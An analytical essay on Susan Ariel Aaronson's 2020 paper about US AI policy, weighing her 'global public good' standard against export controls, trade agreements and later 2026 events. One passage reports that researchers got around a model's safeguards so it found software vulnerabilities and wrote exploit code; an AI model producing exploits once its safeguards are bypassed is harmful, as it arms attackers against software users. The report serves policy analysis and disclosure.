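# Susan Ariel Aaronson's critique of America's uneven approach to AI

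## What is the paper, and by what standard does it judge US policy?

*America's uneven approach to AI and its consequences* (2020), by Susan Ariel Aaronson, is a ten-page paper about US policy on artificial intelligence (AI) during the first Trump administration. Aaronson argued that the administration was helping AI to benefit the whole world while also taking steps that would prevent this, and she called the result "mixed signals". She thought the United States should treat AI as a *global public good*, and she spent most of the paper judging particular policies by that standard.

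Aaronson is a research professor of international affairs at George Washington University, where she founded and directs the Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub. Her university profile also lists her as a senior fellow at CIGI, a Canadian think tank. She studies trade and on data governance, meaning the rules and institutions that decide who may collect, share and use data and how they must protect it. The paper reflects this focus, with far more on trade agreements and data flows than on how AI systems work.

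Aaronson wrote the paper as a chapter of *Great Decisions 2020*, a book of foreign-policy briefings that the Foreign Policy Association publishes for citizens' discussion groups. The Aspen Institute's *Edlis Neeson Great Decisions* (2020) lists eight weekly meetings of one such group in Colorado, run by volunteer moderators. The topics included Red Sea security and, on March 12, AI and data. In April 2020 an institute at George Washington University reissued the chapter as a working paper, keeping the book's page numbers, discussion questions and reminder about reader ballots.

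That origin explains why the paper is an expert's briefing for general readers, with no footnotes and no stated method for choosing which policies to count or how much weight to give each. Readers have to take many of its figures on trust. The latest events it covers date from the autumn of 2019. Aaronson had already made the case more briefly that year in a *South China Morning Post* article, *The Trump administration's approach to artificial intelligence is not that smart*, where she used the phrase "mixed messages".

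### The American AI Initiative

The paper centres on Executive Order 13859, which President Trump signed on February 11, 2019. An executive order is a written directive to federal agencies that a later president can revoke. This one, published in the Federal Register as *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), launched the American AI Initiative. It required research agencies to make AI a budget priority, without specifying an amount. Agencies also had to look for federal data and computer models they could open to outside researchers, and the government's standards institute had 180 days to plan the US role in setting technical standards for AI.

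The order told research agencies to explore joint work with foreign partners and allies, "so all collaborators can benefit from each other's investment". It also told White House officials to write an action plan within 120 days, classified if necessary, to protect the American advantage in AI against "strategic competitors and foreign adversaries". The drafters evidently saw no contradiction between these instructions. A country can cooperate with allies while shutting out rivals, and a defender of the policy could answer Aaronson that the signals were mixed because they were meant for different audiences.

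The Initiative built on work under President Obama. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (October 2016) set out seven strategies for federally funded research, covering long-term investment, collaboration between people and AI, ethical and legal questions, safety, shared datasets, standards, and the supply of researchers. The government had spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI-related research in 2015. The Council wanted federal money to go where companies were unlikely to spend, because some research suffers from "the typical underinvestment problem surrounding public goods". US AI policy therefore used the idea of a public good before Aaronson did, though in a narrower sense than hers.

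The Trump administration kept the plan and revised it as *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019). NITRD, the federal programme that published the revision, reported that the experts and companies it consulted thought every part of the 2016 version was still relevant, but wanted more attention to trustworthy AI and to partnerships with business.

### From overfishing to shared data

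Aaronson began her argument with the damage that warming, pollution and overfishing are doing to the oceans, which no country can repair alone. Scholars call this a *wicked problem*, which Aaronson described as one so complex that it needs innovative, cost-effective and global solutions. As an example of how AI can help, she cited OceanMind, a non-profit group that uses satellite data and AI to compare ships' movements with historical patterns and identify probable overfishing. She gave no figures for how much overfishing the group had found or stopped, so the example shows only that this use is plausible.

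Aaronson wrote that AI can be described as a global public good because it might help with problems of this kind. Private firms supply most AI, and she argued that markets alone will not spread it, or the capacity to build it, evenly around the world. She added that for AI to fit the description, its data must be as diverse and correct as possible, and researchers from many countries must compete to develop it.

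Most of the argument depends on the condition about data. AI systems that learn from examples need a large and varied supply of them. The examples must also be accurate, because the systems cannot tell reliable data from unreliable data, and bad data leads to wrong or discriminatory results. Aaronson concluded from this large and changing demand for data that "no nation alone can govern AI" and that governments need principles and rules that work together across borders.

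This step is too quick, because a system can need enormous amounts of data without needing it from everywhere. The American and Chinese data giants she describes got their lead with the data they already had. The argument also needs the premise that a system meant to work well for people in many countries needs data about people in many countries. That premise is reasonable and fits her demand for diversity, but it matters much less to a government that only wants AI to work at home. The newspaper version makes the more careful claim that no nation can govern AI alone "without interoperable policies to govern data", which leaves national governments a good deal to do.

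Aaronson also argued for open research. She said science improves through what she called an international feedback loop, in which many people at many levels test and correct each other's work, and that this requires a free and open environment. In her view, even Chinese competition, which US officials treated as a threat, "invigorates American researchers". She did not compare open research programmes with closed ones, so this is an informed opinion about how science works. Finally, she argued that the United States should act because it held the largest share of the world market for AI services and therefore had the most at stake in how AI spread.

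### Who has the data

Economists usually use "information asymmetry" to mean that one party to a deal knows more than the other. Aaronson used the term more loosely, to mean unequal access to data and to the means of exploiting it. In her account, a firm with a lot of computing power can get more out of a large dataset than a firm without it. It turns the data into new products, and people's use of those products generates more data, which the firm uses to develop the next ones. She named Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Tencent as firms that already had this advantage.

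She found the same inequality between countries. Of the 30 largest internet companies by market value, she counted 18 in the United States, 6 in China, one each in Australia, Argentina, Canada and Japan, and none in the European Union. That leaves two companies unaccounted for, and the paper gives no source to check against, but two companies would not change American and Chinese dominance. The count is also only a proxy, since she conceded that there was "no clear data" on firms that develop and sell AI. Most developing countries, she wrote, lacked the expertise, capital or infrastructure to build such firms.

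The passage gives a reason for policy, because without intervention the benefits of AI will gather where the data already is. But it is also evidence that a few firms can keep the means of making AI to themselves, which is unusual for a public good.

### Is AI a public good?

Most economists use the definition set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, under which a good is public only if it is both *non-rival* and *non-excludable*. A good is non-rival if one person's use leaves no less for anyone else, and non-excludable if nobody can practicably keep others from using it. National defence is the textbook case. "AI" covers several things that differ in which of these tests they meet, and the fish that OceanMind monitors differ from them too.

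| | Does one person's use leave less for others? | Can someone keep others out? | Economists' term |
|---|---|---|---|
| A published research finding | No | Hardly, unless a patent covers it | Public good |
| Access to a company's AI model | Very little, while its servers have room | Yes | Club good |
| Time on AI chips | Yes | Yes | Private good |
| Fish in the open sea | Yes | Hardly | Common-pool resource |

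Computing power is the hardest case for her. Garrido-Merchán (2026) observes in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* that only a handful of firms and states have the clusters of specialised chips needed to train frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, a United Nations University study, that even an openly licensed model can stay out of reach for people who lack the data, computing power and expertise to run it. A UN-backed alliance keeps a register of "digital public goods", mostly open software, that meet a nine-part standard. The register had 241 entries at the beginning of 2026. Tshilidzi Marwala, the university's rector, notes in the study's foreword that no AI system had yet gained formal recognition.

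Governments can also exclude people from AI. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, point out that US limits on transferring AI technology abroad could divide the world into AI "haves" and "have-nots", and that this counts against calling the technology a global public good. They instead consider whether the *safety* of advanced AI is one. Everyone gains if a dangerous system is never released, including those who contributed nothing to preventing it, and companies will spend too little on safety because they bear the cost but capture only part of the benefit. Safety therefore fits the economists' definition of a public good much better than AI services do. It would also be a different standard from Aaronson's, since some safety research makes AI more capable and a government might have good reason not to share it.

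Aaronson also called the research world a "commons", like the internet and the oceans, where many people share resources that selfish users can destroy and good governance can preserve. This complicates matters because commons and public goods fail in different ways. People overuse a fishery because each fisher keeps their whole catch but bears only a small part of the damage. Research findings do not run out when people use them, and the usual problem is that too few people pay to produce them.

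Garrido-Merchán draws on the political economist Elinor Ostrom, whose work offers a way to make sense of the comparison. Ostrom studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had managed successfully for generations, and she and Charlotte Hess later extended the idea to knowledge. Copying a dataset does not diminish it, but somebody has to check, document and host it, and that labour is scarce. On this reading, shared research does need looking after. But Ostrom's cases also pose a problem for Aaronson, because the first feature of the lasting ones was a clear boundary around who may use the resource. Officials who wanted to restrict foreign access to American laboratories could have cited that in support.

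### What is left of the standard

The claim is sound if it is narrowed to research knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes the idea of a steam engine, which is a public good, from any particular steam engine, which is not. The same distinction applies to a published method for training AI and a company's trained model. The narrower claim supports public funding and open publication. It also explains why the United States might pay more than its share. Blomquist and colleagues describe states that gain so much from a public good that it is worth providing whatever others do, and Aaronson's point about the American market share fits that description. But the narrower claim has little bearing on trade agreements, personal data or the conduct of large companies, which take up much of her paper.

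The other repair is to read her as talking about reach. She defined global public goods as those whose "benefits and/or costs" may reach every country, person and generation. Her exact wording appears in the Nautilus Institute's *What are global public goods?*, attributed to Inge Kaul and Ronald Mendoza, whom she did not credit. They meant to depart from the textbook definition. In *How to Improve the Provision of Global Public Goods*, Kaul, Conceição and colleagues distinguish a good's potential to be public from whether it is actually open to all, which they treat as largely a matter of policy. Schools can turn pupils away, yet most countries have chosen to make basic education free to everyone. Patents, by contrast, restrict knowledge that could otherwise spread at almost no cost.

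On this view, Aaronson would be claiming that AI's benefits *could* reach everyone and that governments help decide whether they do, so the fact that companies can withhold AI is no objection. She used the idea this way in practice when she sorted policies by whether they let more or fewer people benefit from AI.

"Global public good" is a loose standard. Long and Woolley (2009), in *Global Public Goods*, argue that the concept works better as rhetoric than as analysis, because a good that looks public in the abstract looks private once it is described in detail. Health, for example, is for everyone, but a surgeon can operate on only one patient at a time. "AI" is about as abstract as "health", and a great many technologies could benefit all countries.

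Aaronson's standard is harder to apply because her definition includes "costs", or harms that cross borders, as well as benefits. Keeping face-recognition software from a government that would use it to persecute a minority might therefore serve the standard just as well as sharing a medical tool. The definition does not settle how to weigh the harm such a restriction prevents against the research it cuts off, and Aaronson had to judge this separately for each policy.

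## Where did the paper find US policy inconsistent?

Aaronson listed five areas in which the Trump administration was taking steps that could spread the benefits of AI and six in which its steps could restrict them. Several entries include both praise and criticism.

### Steps that helped

The first area of inconsistency was plans and ethics. Aaronson credited the administration with extending Obama's research plan and with joining 41 other countries in May 2019 in an agreement on trustworthy AI at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. She thought this helped build an international consensus on the ethical use of AI. The State Department had also asked the public which surveillance tools American firms should be free to export, including face recognition and software that analyses how people walk. She called this leadership, but complained that the United States had not discussed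 the question with other governments. She also objected that officials had consulted businesses about AI strategy but not ethicists, workers' associations or civil society groups.

On research, she noted that the administration wanted more money for AI while trying to cut most spending outside defence. Her example was a programme on fairness in AI run by Amazon and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research. It offered an initial $7.6 million in three-year grants of $750,000 to $1.2 million each, enough for six to ten projects. Amazon paid half and had no say in who received the money. The total was tiny beside a federal AI budget that had already passed $1 billion a year. Adam Thierer, a researcher at the Mercatus Center, describes a larger problem in *U.S. Artificial Intelligence Governance in the Obama-Trump Years*. In early 2020 the administration proposed doubling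 research spending on AI and quantum computing while announcing cuts to basic research at the NSF.

Aaronson oddly listed competition policy among the helpful steps. She wrote that officials wanted America's data giants to beat foreign rivals but were under pressure to rein in Amazon, Google and Facebook, and had been slow to investigate them. Regulation would raise the firms' costs and leave them less to spend on AI. But she also cited some antitrust inquiries, some fines by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and a Patent Office consultation on whether inventors should be able to patent AI. She did not report that any of these steps had yet made a market more competitive.

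Aaronson had a better case on public data, the data that governments collect and hold. The administration kept Obama's policy of publishing federal data online in machine-readable formats. She wrote that the United States was also the first country to include public data provisions in trade agreements, in deals with Mexico and Canada and then with Japan. She acknowledged that the commitment is weak, because governments can choose whether to publish data and need only try to make what they publish open and machine-readable. But she thought researchers would still benefit, and that the administration had promoted AI as a public good "without direct intent".

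### The US-Japan clause on personal information

The last helpful step Aaronson lists, protecting personal data in trade agreements, is itself mixed. The *Agreement between Japan and the United States of America Concerning Digital Trade* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2019), signed on October 7, 2019, contains one article on moving data and another on protecting it.

Under the article on moving data, neither government may stop a business from sending information, including personal information, across the border unless the restriction serves a legitimate public policy objective and goes no further than necessary. The article on protection requires each country to have "a legal framework that provides for the protection of the personal information" of people who trade online. A footnote allows a country to meet this requirement through a comprehensive privacy law, separate laws for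 particular sectors, or laws that enforce companies' voluntary promises.

The footnote fits the law the United States already had, so the country could sign without changing its law. Suppose a customer in Osaka buys from an American website whose privacy policy promises very little. The customer's data can go to the United States. The FTC can hold the company to its promises but has little to enforce. Japan cannot object under this clause that American protection is too weak. It could try to restrict such transfers, but it would have to defend the restriction as necessary.

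Aaronson observed that the clause is binding but requires only a framework, and does not require countries to protect personal data. This is slightly unfair, since a law that protected nothing would not comply, but her main point holds because the clause sets no level of protection. The agreement also encourages the two countries to make their privacy rules work together, but does not require it. She concluded that the United States had provided "a floor, which may be insufficient to sustain trust in AI". She offered no evidence of how far people's trust in AI depends on privacy law, so her argument supports nothing stronger than "may".

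The US trade office's *Fact Sheet US-Japan Digital Trade Agreement* promised "enforceable consumer protections, including for privacy". The agreement has no procedure for settling disputes between the two governments, so consumers can enforce only what their own country's law gives them. Supporters of such deals put more weight on the freedom regulators keep. The R Street Institute's *The US-Japan trade agreement* welcomed the deal as a major advance and noted that the earlier agreement with Mexico and Canada still lets each country regulate for privacy if its rules are no stricter than necessary.

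That earlier agreement also said more about personal data, as the text in the International Trade Administration's *Digital Trade* (2023) shows. The three governments recognised nine privacy principles, including limits on what companies collect and how they use it, and agreed that they should take account of OECD guidelines. The Japanese agreement contains none of this. Aaronson did not mention the difference, though it would have helped her case. The US is not alone in accepting such a weak minimum standard. The EU accepted a very similar clause in 2024, in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Protocol Amending the Agreement between the European Union and Japan*, though it kept more freedom to restrict transfers on privacy grounds.

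### Security, investment and visas

Aaronson's second list begins with the complaint that the United States over-emphasised AI's military role. By 2019 almost every branch of the armed forces had an AI arm. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, spoke of "a contest for the character of the international order". His remark is weak evidence of a nationalist outlook, because he wanted to win that contest together with allies, and Aaronson elsewhere quotes him comparing AI to electricity rather than to a weapon.

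Aaronson also objected to barriers to foreign investment and sales abroad. A 2018 law gave a committee of senior officials more power to block foreign investments on national security grounds, particularly those involving critical technology and sensitive personal data. The Commerce Department was also considering export controls, government limits on selling or sharing a technology abroad. Aaronson argued that controls on AI would make it harder for American firms to work with foreign ones, raise their costs, and slow innovation by reducing their contact with competitors.

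Aaronson dated the Commerce Department's request for comments to January 2019, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018) came out on November 19, 2018. Its AI category covers nearly the whole field, including neural networks, computer vision, speech recognition, machine translation and AI chips, which supports her alarm. But the bureau was asking which specific technologies within the category mattered to security, and how controls would affect American leadership. It also said it did not seek to extend its powers to "fundamental research", which broadly means research intended for publication. That removes some of the danger to open science, but much less of the danger to companies.

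In September 2019, Commerce Department officials said they would develop some controls under an emergency regulation that skips public comment. Aaronson thought this appeared to contradict America's commitment to governing AI democratically.

On immigration, Aaronson argued that limits on work and student visas shrank an already small pool of AI researchers, which includes people who come to the United States to study and then stay. Officials had also warned universities that they could lose research funding if they worked with foreign students or took foreign money. She gave no figures and conceded that foreign student numbers were falling for many reasons. She could have cited Trump's AI order, which, as printed in the Federal Register, requires the fellowship and training programmes that agencies prioritise for AI to give preference to American citizens where the law allows.

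### The blacklisting of Chinese companies

In October 2019 the administration blacklisted eight Chinese technology companies, including the face-recognition developers SenseTime and Megvii and the camera maker Hikvision. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) also covers 20 government bodies in Xinjiang, nearly all of them police bureaus. The US bureau had found that all 28 were implicated in human rights abuses during China's campaign of mass detention and surveillance against Uighurs and other Muslim minorities. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said the aim was to keep American technology from being used "to repress defenseless minority populations", according to Radio Free Asia's *US Blacklists 28 Chinese Entities Citing Rights Abuses in Xinjiang*.

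Aaronson recognised that the United States was the first country to punish Chinese companies for misusing AI, and that doing so reaffirmed its commitment to human rights. She still listed the measure as harmful, because the US had acted without agreeing a strategy with its allies and had signalled that it might not allow international research on face recognition, which also has good uses. China might respond by separating its firms and researchers from American ones.

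Aaronson overstated the measure when she wrote that Americans could not work with these companies. The rule requires a licence to supply them with goods, software or technology covered by US export law, and officials review most applications with a presumption of refusal. Joint research that involved no such transfer would remain legal. Still, institutions react to a blacklist without being told to. WorldECR (2019), a trade-control journal, relayed a report that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was reviewing a joint project with SenseTime because of the listing. Aaronson feared this effect on research, but it does not show that the rule did more harm than good. She never weighed the lost research against the surveillance that the rule was meant to hinder.

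### Online speech and privacy

Aaronson also blamed the administration for alienating allies over hate speech and disinformation, which AI-powered bots help to spread. This was partly because of Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally protects online platforms from being treated as the publishers of what their users post. American negotiators had written similar protection into the agreement with Mexico and Canada. Aaronson understated her own case when she said the language did not inhibit a country's ability to regulate platforms. It does, because governments may still enforce criminal and intellectual property law but may not hold a platform liable for harm from a user's post as if the platform had written it.

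The other part was the Christchurch Call, a pledge by governments and technology companies to act against terrorist and violent extremist content online. New Zealand and France launched it in May 2019, after a gunman livestreamed the murder of 51 people at two mosques. The White House said it supported the Call's overall goals but was not "currently in a position to join", according to BuzzFeed News' *The US Isn't Signing A Pledge To Fight Online Extremism After Christchurch*. Officials cited constitutional concerns, but according to an Atlantic Council article, nothing in the Call requires governments to impose speech codes.

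The United States joined two years later, under President Biden. The White House said in its *Statement by Press Secretary Jen Psaki* (2021) that the country would take no steps that violated the First Amendment. The Trump administration could have signed with the same reservation, so Aaronson was right that it had a choice. She had also criticised the government for not punishing companies that carried extremist content, but a pledge it could join with that reservation did not oblige it to punish them.

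The last item on the list is the lack of a national data protection law. Three states had passed such laws by June 2019, and twelve more were considering them. Aaronson argued that this gap also put foreigners at risk, because American companies dominate AI services and hold data about people everywhere. As evidence that existing enforcement was weak, she cited the FTC's $5 billion fine on Facebook over Cambridge Analytica, a firm that had harvested millions of users' data without consent for political targeting. Unnamed analysts thought the fine was too small to make Facebook protect data properly. She did not compare it with Facebook's income or with other privacy fines, so readers cannot tell whether the analysts were right. The paper also lists FTC fines on the data giants among the helpful steps, under competition.

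### The comparison with Europe

Aaronson used the European Union to show that a government could pursue AI while protecting the public. The EU had heavily fined large firms for anti-competitive conduct. Its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gave people more control over their data and barred companies from leaving certain decisions that affect people's rights entirely to AI. Brazil, India and others had built on the European model, and the EU had recognised 12 countries as protecting data well enough to exchange data freely with it.

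Aaronson also found faults in Europe's approach. European AI firms were much smaller than American ones and lacked their pools of data. The GDPR raised innovators' costs, the EU's Copyright Directive threatened free expression, and efforts against disinformation risked giving companies powers over speech that governments should keep. She was also uneasy about an October 2019 ruling that let Europe's courts order platforms to take down hateful posts. The ruling left unclear what a company should do when a post is illegal in one country and legal in another, or how the company could find such posts without searching everyone's.

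Even so, Aaronson concluded that the EU, "in contrast with the U.S.", was open to international collaboration. Her example was an AI panel set up by France and Canada, only one of which is an EU member. The contrast is also hard to reconcile with her first list, where the United States joins the OECD agreement. The EU's system of letting data flow freely only to approved countries is a barrier to the rest, but she treated it just as a standard that other countries were striving to meet.

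### Contradiction or trade-off?

Aaronson's conclusions do not always match her lists. She called the American strategy "comprehensive" and then said the administration had no "coherent policies that could advance AI globally". Both statements can be true, since a strategy can cover every subject and still contain conflicting policies. Other mismatches are harder to explain. She faulted policy on encryption, which she never examined, and the Japanese agreement she discussed bars both governments from demanding the keys to commercial encryption products as a condition of sale. She also faulted policy on access to public data after praising it, and policy on competition after listing it as a helpful step.

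Aaronson criticized the lack of a US privacy law but did not recommend that Congress pass one. She did recommend that the United States help other countries write national data plans that adequately protect personal data, although by her own account it had not adequately protected such data at home.

Aaronson's standard was whether people around the world could benefit from AI, but she often condemned a policy because it would make American firms less competitive, which is a different test. If an export control reduced American companies' sales but foreign suppliers filled the gap, the world would lose little.

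Trump's order stated the administration's aim as "both promoting and protecting American advancements in AI". Investment screening, export controls and the blacklist fit that aim. They trade some openness for some security, and whether that was worthwhile depends on the size of the threats, which Aaronson did not try to estimate. Thierer similarly explains much of the rest by what he sees as a consistent "light-touch" approach to regulating AI under both Obama and Trump, which would account for the voluntary ethics principles and the missing privacy law.

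"Uneven" is a fairer word than "contradictory", which Aaronson had used in her newspaper article. The charge of inconsistency is strongest where a policy worked against the administration's own aims. Turning away foreign researchers can weaken a country's lead in research, and a blacklist is easier to evade if allies have not agreed to it.

Aaronson ended by recommending that the United States restrict AI research collaboration only where it has identified a threat to national security. She also recommended that it demand more transparency from AI companies about their data, their use of AI and their investments, and work with international organisations to help other countries plan how to regulate and exchange data.

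## Has the US opened its AI to the world, as she advised?

The US has mostly not opened its AI to the world. Since 2020, US administrations have promoted AI sales abroad while cutting off more of what China needs to build its own. In June 2026, the Trump administration briefly barred all foreigners from using two of the most capable American models. The US has done even less to help other countries govern their data.

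Aaronson's first recommendation was to limit AI research collaboration only in areas "that pose an identified threat to national security". She added that policymakers should stop thinking of AI as a race that one country wins at the others' expense, and should do more to spread expertise. She did not say who has to identify the threat, how specific it must be, or whether the public should see the evidence. Her wider argument about global public goods extends to chip sales and access to finished models, but the recommendation covers only research, so a government could follow it and still refuse both.

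### The case for a race

*The American AI Century* (2019), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, is one statement of the opposing view. Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, wrote in the foreword that the United States should respond to AI as it had to the space race. China intended to lead the world in AI by 2030 and saw it as a way to overtake America economically and militarily. The American share of the world's research spending had fallen from 69 percent in 1960 to 28 percent in 2016. Authoritarian states were already using AI for surveillance and repression, so Work thought it mattered which country set the norms.

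These advocates also argued that nobody can separate AI's military uses from its civilian ones. CNAS's *Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) compared AI to electricity or the combustion engine rather than to a particular weapon. Aaronson quoted General Shanahan making the same comparison, but electricity has military uses too. Software that recognises objects in photographs can count crops or pick out targets, and improving it for one purpose improves it for the other. If most AI research is like this, there may be no separate dangerous "area" for Aaronson's rule to single out.

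This argument alone would justify restricting almost anything, but CNAS did not take it that far. It looked for a physical bottleneck and proposed that the US work with the few other countries that produce the machines for making advanced chips to limit China's access to those machines. It wanted more research with foreign partners because it believed decades of experience had shown that this brought "great benefit and little detriment". It also wanted Congress to raise the cap on H-1B visas, which let companies hire skilled foreign workers, and to remove the cap for people with advanced degrees. Although CNAS believed in competition, it largely agreed with Aaronson on research and immigration.

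The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, aims partly to have the rest of the world use American AI, hardware and standards, according to Kerry (2026) in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*. Aaronson had treated the AI race as a reason governments close themselves off. In the Action Plan, it is also a reason to open up, at least to customers, because the country that supplies everyone's AI can expect to set the standards.

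### Chips, customers and workers

The largest restrictions began under President Biden. In 2022 the United States limited exports of advanced chips to China, Russia and some other countries, and it repeatedly tightened the rules afterwards. Officials did at least name a threat, saying they wanted to keep the chips out of weapons and surveillance systems. In *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies*, Aaronson (2025) objected that the constant changes confused trading partners and raised foreign companies' costs. The Netherlands, Japan, Britain and Canada adopted their own controls. That partly answers her earlier complaint that the US acted without its allies, although she wrote that American policymakers had "bullied" some governments into complying.

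In late 2024 the Biden administration also restricted American investment in Chinese AI and limited access by China, Russia, Iran and other adversaries to large collections of Americans' sensitive data. Aaronson attributed the data rule to the lack of a national privacy law. Without one, the government had improvised protection against particular countries.

The broadest measure, a rule on "AI diffusion" that the Commerce Department issued in January 2025, never took effect. It would have let a small group of close allies buy advanced chips fairly freely, barred adversaries from buying them, and capped sales to most other countries. One purpose was to stop chips reaching China through third countries, but the rule would also have limited many friendly countries that had not been accused of wrongdoing, which was far from what Aaronson advised. The Trump administration announced in May 2025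 that it would rescind the rule, and in July Trump ordered officials to promote exports of complete packages of American AI, from chips to applications.

In December 2025 Trump also agreed to let Nvidia sell a powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the proceeds. Supporters argue that such sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American hardware. But the payment does not make the chip any safer in Chinese hands, and there was no security reason to withhold it unless it was dangerous.

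Immigration policy, however, became more restrictive. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions for workers abroad. The fee went against the advice of both Aaronson and CNAS, which had wanted more H-1B visas because it thought the United States was in a contest with China.

### "AI nationalism"

By 2024 Aaronson was calling what worried her "AI nationalism." George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet on AI Nationalism* (2024) describes her distinction between policies that build up a country's own AI and policies that hamper the production or trade of foreign AI, whether or not officials intend this. For example, a grant to a local start-up is the first kind of policy, and a ban on selling chips to a rival is the second.

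In the 2025 article she asked whether such bans amount to "beggar-thy-neighbour" policies. The economist Joan Robinson used that phrase in the 1930s for measures that benefit one country at the expense of others, such as devaluing a currency to increase exports. Aaronson called the United States "an extreme example" because it had limited China's access to chips, personal data and capital. Her milder examples were a European Union plan to open a set of AI supercomputers only to European users and an American programme that offered computing time only to researchers in the United States. She thought these schemes might distort trade but were not designed to.

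The label fits the American case less well than she suggests. The governments Robinson described wanted jobs at home, whereas chip controls reduce American companies' sales. Aaronson acknowledged that officials may act for security reasons, and that trade agreements make exceptions for these, but she did not work out how much the controls improved security. She argues more convincingly that limiting foreign competition can leave a few giant companies dominating the market at home, with less reason to innovate or treat customers well. She had also become more careful about her standard, writing that AI can be a public good *when* people use it on complex problems facing society.

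### The order against foreign users

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models built on the same underlying system, which is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while only selected partners could use Mythos. Three days later the government ordered the company to deny both models to all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for everyone.

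The government was worried because Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. But according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company later reported that several weaker models, one of them Chinese, could find the same vulnerabilities. Most of what is known about the evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing down the danger.

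Even if the danger was greater than Anthropic believed, restricting access by nationality was a poor way to deal with it. An American criminal can exploit a gap in a model's safeguards as easily as a foreign criminal can, but the order would have kept out a security team at a British bank and left the American criminal with access. The government was using export law, which is built around foreign countries and persons, to deal with a product flaw. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls.

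The dispute ended with a narrower remedy. Anthropic trained a filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. On June 26 the government let a first group of American organisations use Mythos again. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts that group at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable was available worldwide again the next day.

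Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with officials on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the department could reimpose the restrictions if the company did not meet these commitments or if circumstances changed. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch".

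Kerry, who was acting commerce secretary under Obama, thinks the episode damaged the administration's own export plan, because foreign governments will hesitate to depend on models they can lose overnight. He notes that 46 countries are putting public money into about 135 projects to build AI under their own control. Many of those projects must have begun before June, so the wish for independence predates the cutoff, which can only have strengthened it.

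### The pause in code-breaking research

A harder case for Aaronson's recommendation arose later in 2026. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. VandeHei (2026) writes in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, was alarmed, and the administration asked the companies to pause the work. One fear was that China would steal it.

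VandeHei was unsure whether every company complied. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, cites unnamed sources who say Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all did.

This looks like an identified threat. Officials knew of specific weaknesses, could describe the harm and had a plausible thief in mind. They also asked for a pause on one subject, regardless of the researchers' nationality. Aaronson's recommendation seems to allow such a pause.

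Even a correctly identified threat does not show that pausing was wise, because the restriction a government chooses may do nothing to reduce it. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) argued that slowing legitimate research will not keep adversaries from making similar discoveries, and that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. If China is close to the same results on its own, a pause mainly delays defenders, but it might help a great deal if China could get those results only by theft. The companies did restrict access to their findings and withhold their methods, which limits what gets out without stopping the research. Aaronson's recommendation would be more useful if it also called for checking whether a restriction works and whether a milder one would be enough.

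According to Reuters, the NSA is considering lasting rules that might require people in the AI industry to hold security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and might give the agency the first look at important findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements. Because the government normally grants clearances only to citizens, a clearance requirement would shut most foreign researchers out of this work, even those already in American laboratories. That would turn a response to a particular discovery into the kind of general barrier Aaronson opposed.

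The secrecy is also a problem. The companies and the government had been discussing the matter privately since the summer, but the public warning came only in December. There were good reasons not to publicize the weaknesses, but outside researchers and allies cannot dispute a threat they have not heard of. VandeHei, who largely approves of the government's response, also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and he likens this to "a secret regulatory regime".

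### Did the restrictions backfire?

Aaronson predicted in 2020 that American restrictions could push China to concentrate on its own innovation. Her 2025 article gives some evidence that they did. In 2022 the Chinese government issued Document 79, which required state-owned companies in finance, energy and other sectors to replace foreign software by 2027. By March 2024, 17 Chinese city governments had promised AI start-ups vouchers for computing time, which the chip controls had made more expensive.

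But China wanted self-reliance before the controls. In 2017 it published a plan to build up its own AI industry, and in 2019 CNAS described it as already trying to make advanced chips at home. The controls probably made an existing policy more urgent.

They have not kept Chinese companies from making competitive models. Rohozinski notes in *Sovereignty by Download* that Kimi K2.6, from a Beijing start-up, briefly led a ranking of open-weight models in April 2026. Anyone can download an open-weight model, adapt it and run it on their own machines.

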